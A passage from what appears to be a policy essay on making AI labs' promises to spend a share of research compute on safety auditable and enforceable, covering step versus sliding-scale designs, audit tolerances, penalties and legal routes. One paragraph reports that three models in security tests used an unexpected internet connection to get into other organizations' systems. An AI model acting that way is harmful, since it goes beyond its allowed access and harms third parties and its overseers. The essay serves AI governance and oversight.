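Publishing bands instead of exact figures makes the disclosed information about as coarse as under a step commitment, while the obligation still changes smoothly. But a lab required to deliver 19.9 percent that delivered only 15.1 would appear to be on target, because both figures fall in the same band.

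The auditor's statement protects the lab best, and existing proposals include similar confidential channels. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have developers send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential reports summarizing the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. OpenAI proposes sharing measurements of AI-driven AI progress with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, and having qualified outsiders evaluate those measurements. Neither proposal mentions a safety share, but a lab could report one through either channel.

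The best arrangement is probably a mixture in which the auditor publishes "met" or "not met" straight after each quarter and the lab releases the actual figures a year later. At 14 points a year, the score would by then be 14 points out of date and of little use to a rival, but outsiders could still use the figures to check whether the auditor's verdicts had been right.

### When has the lab broken its promise?

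The clearest breach of the step rule is that the lab's index reached 180, the time allowed to comply ran out, and safety's share stayed at 10 percent. That either happened or it didn't, whereas a breach of the sliding scale is a shortfall that builds up over time. The next table follows a lab that raises its safety share steadily over a year but never quite keeps up with the formula. It assumes no extra time to comply.

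| Quarter | Score | Delivered | Owed, step | Shortfall, step | Owed, sliding scale | Shortfall, sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 12% | 10% | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| 2 | 176 | 14% | 10% | 0 | 16% | 2 points |
| 3 | 179 | 17% | 10% | 0 | 19% | 2 points |
| 4 | 183 | 22% | 30% | 8 points | 23% | 1 point |
| Year, in units | | 65,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 70,000 | 5,000 |

Under the sliding scale, the lab falls slightly short in three of the four quarters. Under the step rule, it complies for three quarters and then commits a serious breach, although over the year it put 5,000 more units into safety than the rule required. The lab therefore has to specify in its promise whether an early surplus counts toward later quarters. Counting it would reward a lab for starting early, which lowered the risk in Gan's model. But a lab could then save up surplus for years and put almost nothing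 into safety once its models were most dangerous. Letting each quarter's surplus expire after a year would limit this.

A step commitment can also be partly breached, as in the fourth quarter, when the lab had raised its share from 12 percent to 22 over the year but was still 8 points short. If the penalty were the same for delivering 22 percent as for delivering 10, a lab that couldn't reach 30 in time would have little reason to raise its share. A fixed penalty would also apply in full to a lab that reached 29.9 percent.

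Misreporting should count as a separate breach under either design. If a lab hides the date it crossed 180, or reports 175 when its tests gave 178, outsiders cannot check whether it kept the rest of its commitment. Misreporting should carry a heavier penalty than an admitted shortfall, because otherwise a lab that is three points short has a reason to lie about it.

Honest mistakes should be treated more leniently. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, recounts how Anthropic ran security tests with a partner on machines it believed had no internet access. The machines were online, and three models used the connection to get into other organizations' systems. The first incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. If a developer can be wrong for three months about whether a machine is online, it can also mislabel a quarter's compute without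 noticing. A lab that finds and reports such an error itself should have to supply the missing compute but face no penalty.

The trigger for a remedy should be something people can settle without a long argument. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which is about agreements between AI agents, suggests attaching a remedy with a "decidable trigger" where records can establish that a failure occurred. Records can establish an index score or a number of chip-hours, but they can't always show that a job was safety research, so in that case the trigger would have to be the auditor's finding.

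### Charges and make-up compute

If a shortfall is measured in units of compute, the lab could pay a set amount for each missing unit. It would then pay a tenth as much for a shortfall of 1,000 units as for one of 10,000. This suits the sliding scale well, and it would also work for partial breaches of a step commitment.

The price for withholding compute from safety must be higher than the cost of that compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, when customers wanted more than it could supply. A lab in that position might willingly pay a dollar for each dollar of compute it withheld from safety. The $2.08 is an average over all of the company's compute, so the right price could be higher or lower. A lab in a close race may also value research compute at more than any revenue it could earn with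 it.

A published fine would also reveal more than a published percentage. If the lab paid $60 million for a two-point shortfall, and rivals knew that the fine was twice the cost of the missing compute, they could work out that the lab spends $1.5 billion a quarter on research compute.

The alternative is to make the lab deliver the missing compute later. Measuring this debt in percentage points rather than units of compute removes the reward for waiting. Suppose the lab is 3 points short in a quarter when it has 100,000 units, so it owes 3,000. If its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it will have 400,000 units a quarter a year later, and 3,000 units will be only 0.75 percent of them. A debt of 3 percentage points would instead require 12,000 units. If the safety teams can't use the extra compute, the lab could give it to outside researchers.

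### How much error should the promise allow?

Suppose an audit's estimate falls within two points of the true share 95 percent of the time. The lab's commitment requires 18 percent, and the audit finds 17. The true share could be between about 15 and 19 percent, so the audit can't prove a one-point shortfall. The obvious answer is a tolerance that puts the lab in breach only if the audit finds less than 16 percent.

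Whether a lab will treat 16 percent as its real target, which is the usual objection, depends on where the error comes from. If the auditor samples jobs at random, the lab can't know in advance whether the sample will favor the lab. The next table gives the chance that the audit finds less than 16 percent.

| Share the lab delivers | Chance of a breach finding in one quarter | Chance of at least one in a year |
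|---|---|---|
| 18% (all it owes) | 2.5% | 10% |
| 17% | 16% | 51% |
| 16% | 50% | 94% |

A lab that used the whole tolerance would almost certainly be caught within a year. But if the auditor counted every job exactly and kept the two-point tolerance, the lab could deliver 16.1 percent indefinitely and save 1,900 units a quarter. The tolerance should therefore be no wider than the audit's error and should shrink as audits improve.

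The table also shows that an honest lab would have a 10 percent chance each year of at least one false finding of a breach. Taking a second, larger sample before any penalty would make false findings much rarer. A separate test of the yearly average would help catch small, persistent shortfalls. Four independent audits together are accurate to about one point, so the lab could be allowed a shortfall of two points in any quarter but only one on average over a year. A lab that was always two points short would then nearly always fail the yearly test. Averaging wouldn't expose mislabeled work, because mislabeling biases every audit in the same direction.

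A two-point tolerance also matters more when the required share is smaller, since it is a fifteenth of a 30 percent share but a fifth of a 10 percent share. Under the step rule, no reasonable tolerance would be large enough to excuse a lab that ignored the whole step. Under the sliding scale, a two-point tolerance covers two index points of progress, so a lab could always stay about seven weeks behind the formula without being in breach.

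A lab must not use error in the index as a second tolerance on top of the audit's. For example, a lab with a measured score of 178 could argue that its true score might be 175, so it owes only 15 percent, and that the audit's tolerance then makes 13 percent enough. To prevent this, the promise should make the published score final. A lab that disagreed with its score could ask for a retest before the quarter began.

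An auditor can also check the lab's internal budget. If it gives safety 16 percent when the promise requires 18, the shortfall can't be explained by random error, as it might be in a sample of jobs. The promise could require the lab to budget for the full share, and allow a tolerance only for differences between the budget and actual use.

### Could a regulator enforce it?

The most direct way to enforce a commitment is through a law like SB 53, under which California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. The law would cover the safety share only if the developer put it in that framework, so a developer could avoid the law by announcing the share in a blog post instead. The developer would also have to publish a justification for any material change to the framework within 30 days, which would create a basic log of revisions.

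The fines are small, however, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Going by the estimate in Tom's Hardware of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use, one percentage point of that compute cost about $30 million a quarter in the first half of 2026. Missing a 20-point step for one quarter would therefore save roughly $600 million, so a lab would worry far more about the publicity than about the fine.

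OpenAI wants a federal law that builds on these state laws and replaces them where they cover the same risks. Under its proposal, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks, and would face "enforceable consequences" if they hadn't. If a framework included a safety share, the auditor would check it once a year, possibly nine months or more after a shortfall in the first quarter.

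The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive consumers. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued in 2023 that this power applied to the promises AI companies had just made to the White House. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* summarizes the FTC's test as whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The test covers half-truths and implied claims as well as outright falsehoods.

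A company may have no legal duty to keep a promise and still deceive people by making it without meaning to keep it, or by later falsely claiming to have kept it. A 2026 analysis in the National Law Review stresses that the White House Accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". That is compatible with Brinsa's argument, also from 2026, that the FTC's inquiry could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence.

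On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials (Curi 2026, *Scoop*). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same day, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. According to Curi, they claim that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That claim is much closer to ordinary consumer protection than a dispute over research budgets would be. In such a dispute, a regulator would have to argue that customers chose a chatbot partly because its maker had promised 30 percent of its research compute to safety. That may be true of some business customers, but it would be hard to prove.

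Both routes work better against a false report than against a missed target, so they are more useful under whichever design requires the lab to publish more specific statements. Under the sliding scale, the lab would publish a score, the share owed and the share delivered every quarter, any of which could be shown to be false.

### Could investors, partners or the public?

Investors can sue if a figure in a stock-market filing is false and they lose money as a result. For the registration statement a company files before selling shares, US law doesn't require investors to show that the company intended to deceive. Courts often dismiss vague claims such as "substantial resources" as sales talk, but a statement that safety received 21 percent of research compute last quarter is either accurate or not.

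Anthropic's filing gives investors no such figure. It only calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

Investors are also unlikely to enforce a safety share. If a lab moved 10,000 units from safety to capability research and its share price rose, they would have no loss to sue over. The harm would fall mostly on people who own no shares. Anthropic's outside investors also could not force the company to keep such a promise by voting, because a single share entrusted to the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

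A contract could give someone a better reason to enforce the promise. If the lab agreed to give any missing compute to a named safety nonprofit, the nonprofit would gain from every shortfall it could prove and would have the right to sue for the compute. Large customers could also make the safety share a condition of their contracts, and governments are the most likely to care about it.

Rival labs would have the strongest interest in holding one another to a shared schedule, but an agreement between competitors to limit capability research could break antitrust law. Companies have asked for exemptions while also calling for more safety regulation, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of those calls. Separate promises by each lab would be legally safer, but no lab could then sue another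 for breaking one.

That leaves public opinion, which works best on promises people can remember. In AI Now Institute's *anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its ai peers*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, summed up Anthropic's original pledge in one sentence, saying that the company would stop building its tools if they became too capable to control. The pledge's simplicity made its loosening easy to criticize, but Anthropic has not restored it. A lab that ignored a step commitment would probably attract the same attention. Few newspapers would report that a lab had delivered 19 percent instead of 21, so the sliding scale depends more on an auditor and on remedies that take effect without public pressure.

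### Two sample clauses

Wording can make a promise easier to enforce by any of these routes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies a test from CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Its author, who led a team at CFIUS, points out that the Accord's signers only "believe" that each company "should" have controls, and that nobody can show such a statement to be false. Government lawyers would insist on "will" or "shall".

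*Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds that before signing, the parties should record what they are assuming, who is responsible for each assumption and what happens if it fails. For the imaginary lab, an evaluator could be responsible for the index score, the lab for the completeness of its compute log, and the auditor for the labels. An annex would set this out, along with the definitions, the test protocol and the log of revisions, so the clauses could be short.

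**Step commitment**

> We will devote at least 10 percent of our research compute to safety research each quarter. We will announce within 14 days when any of our models, released or not, first scores 180 on the index. From the second full quarter after that date, we will devote at least 30 percent. Our auditor will publish each quarter whether we met our share, allowing for the audit error stated in the annex. If we did not, we will stop using any model that scores 180 or more in our own capability research until the auditor confirms a full month at 30 percent.

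**Sliding-scale commitment**

> Each quarter, we will devote at least a minimum share of our research compute to safety research. The minimum percentage will be our best model's index score minus 160, but no lower than 10 or higher than 30. We will use the score at the start of the quarter, counting both released and unreleased models, and will not revise it. Our auditor will publish each quarter whether we met the minimum, and we will publish the figures a year later. If the auditor finds that we fell more than two percentage points short in a quarter, or more than one point short on average over four quarters, we will add one and a half times the missing points to our share over the next two quarters.
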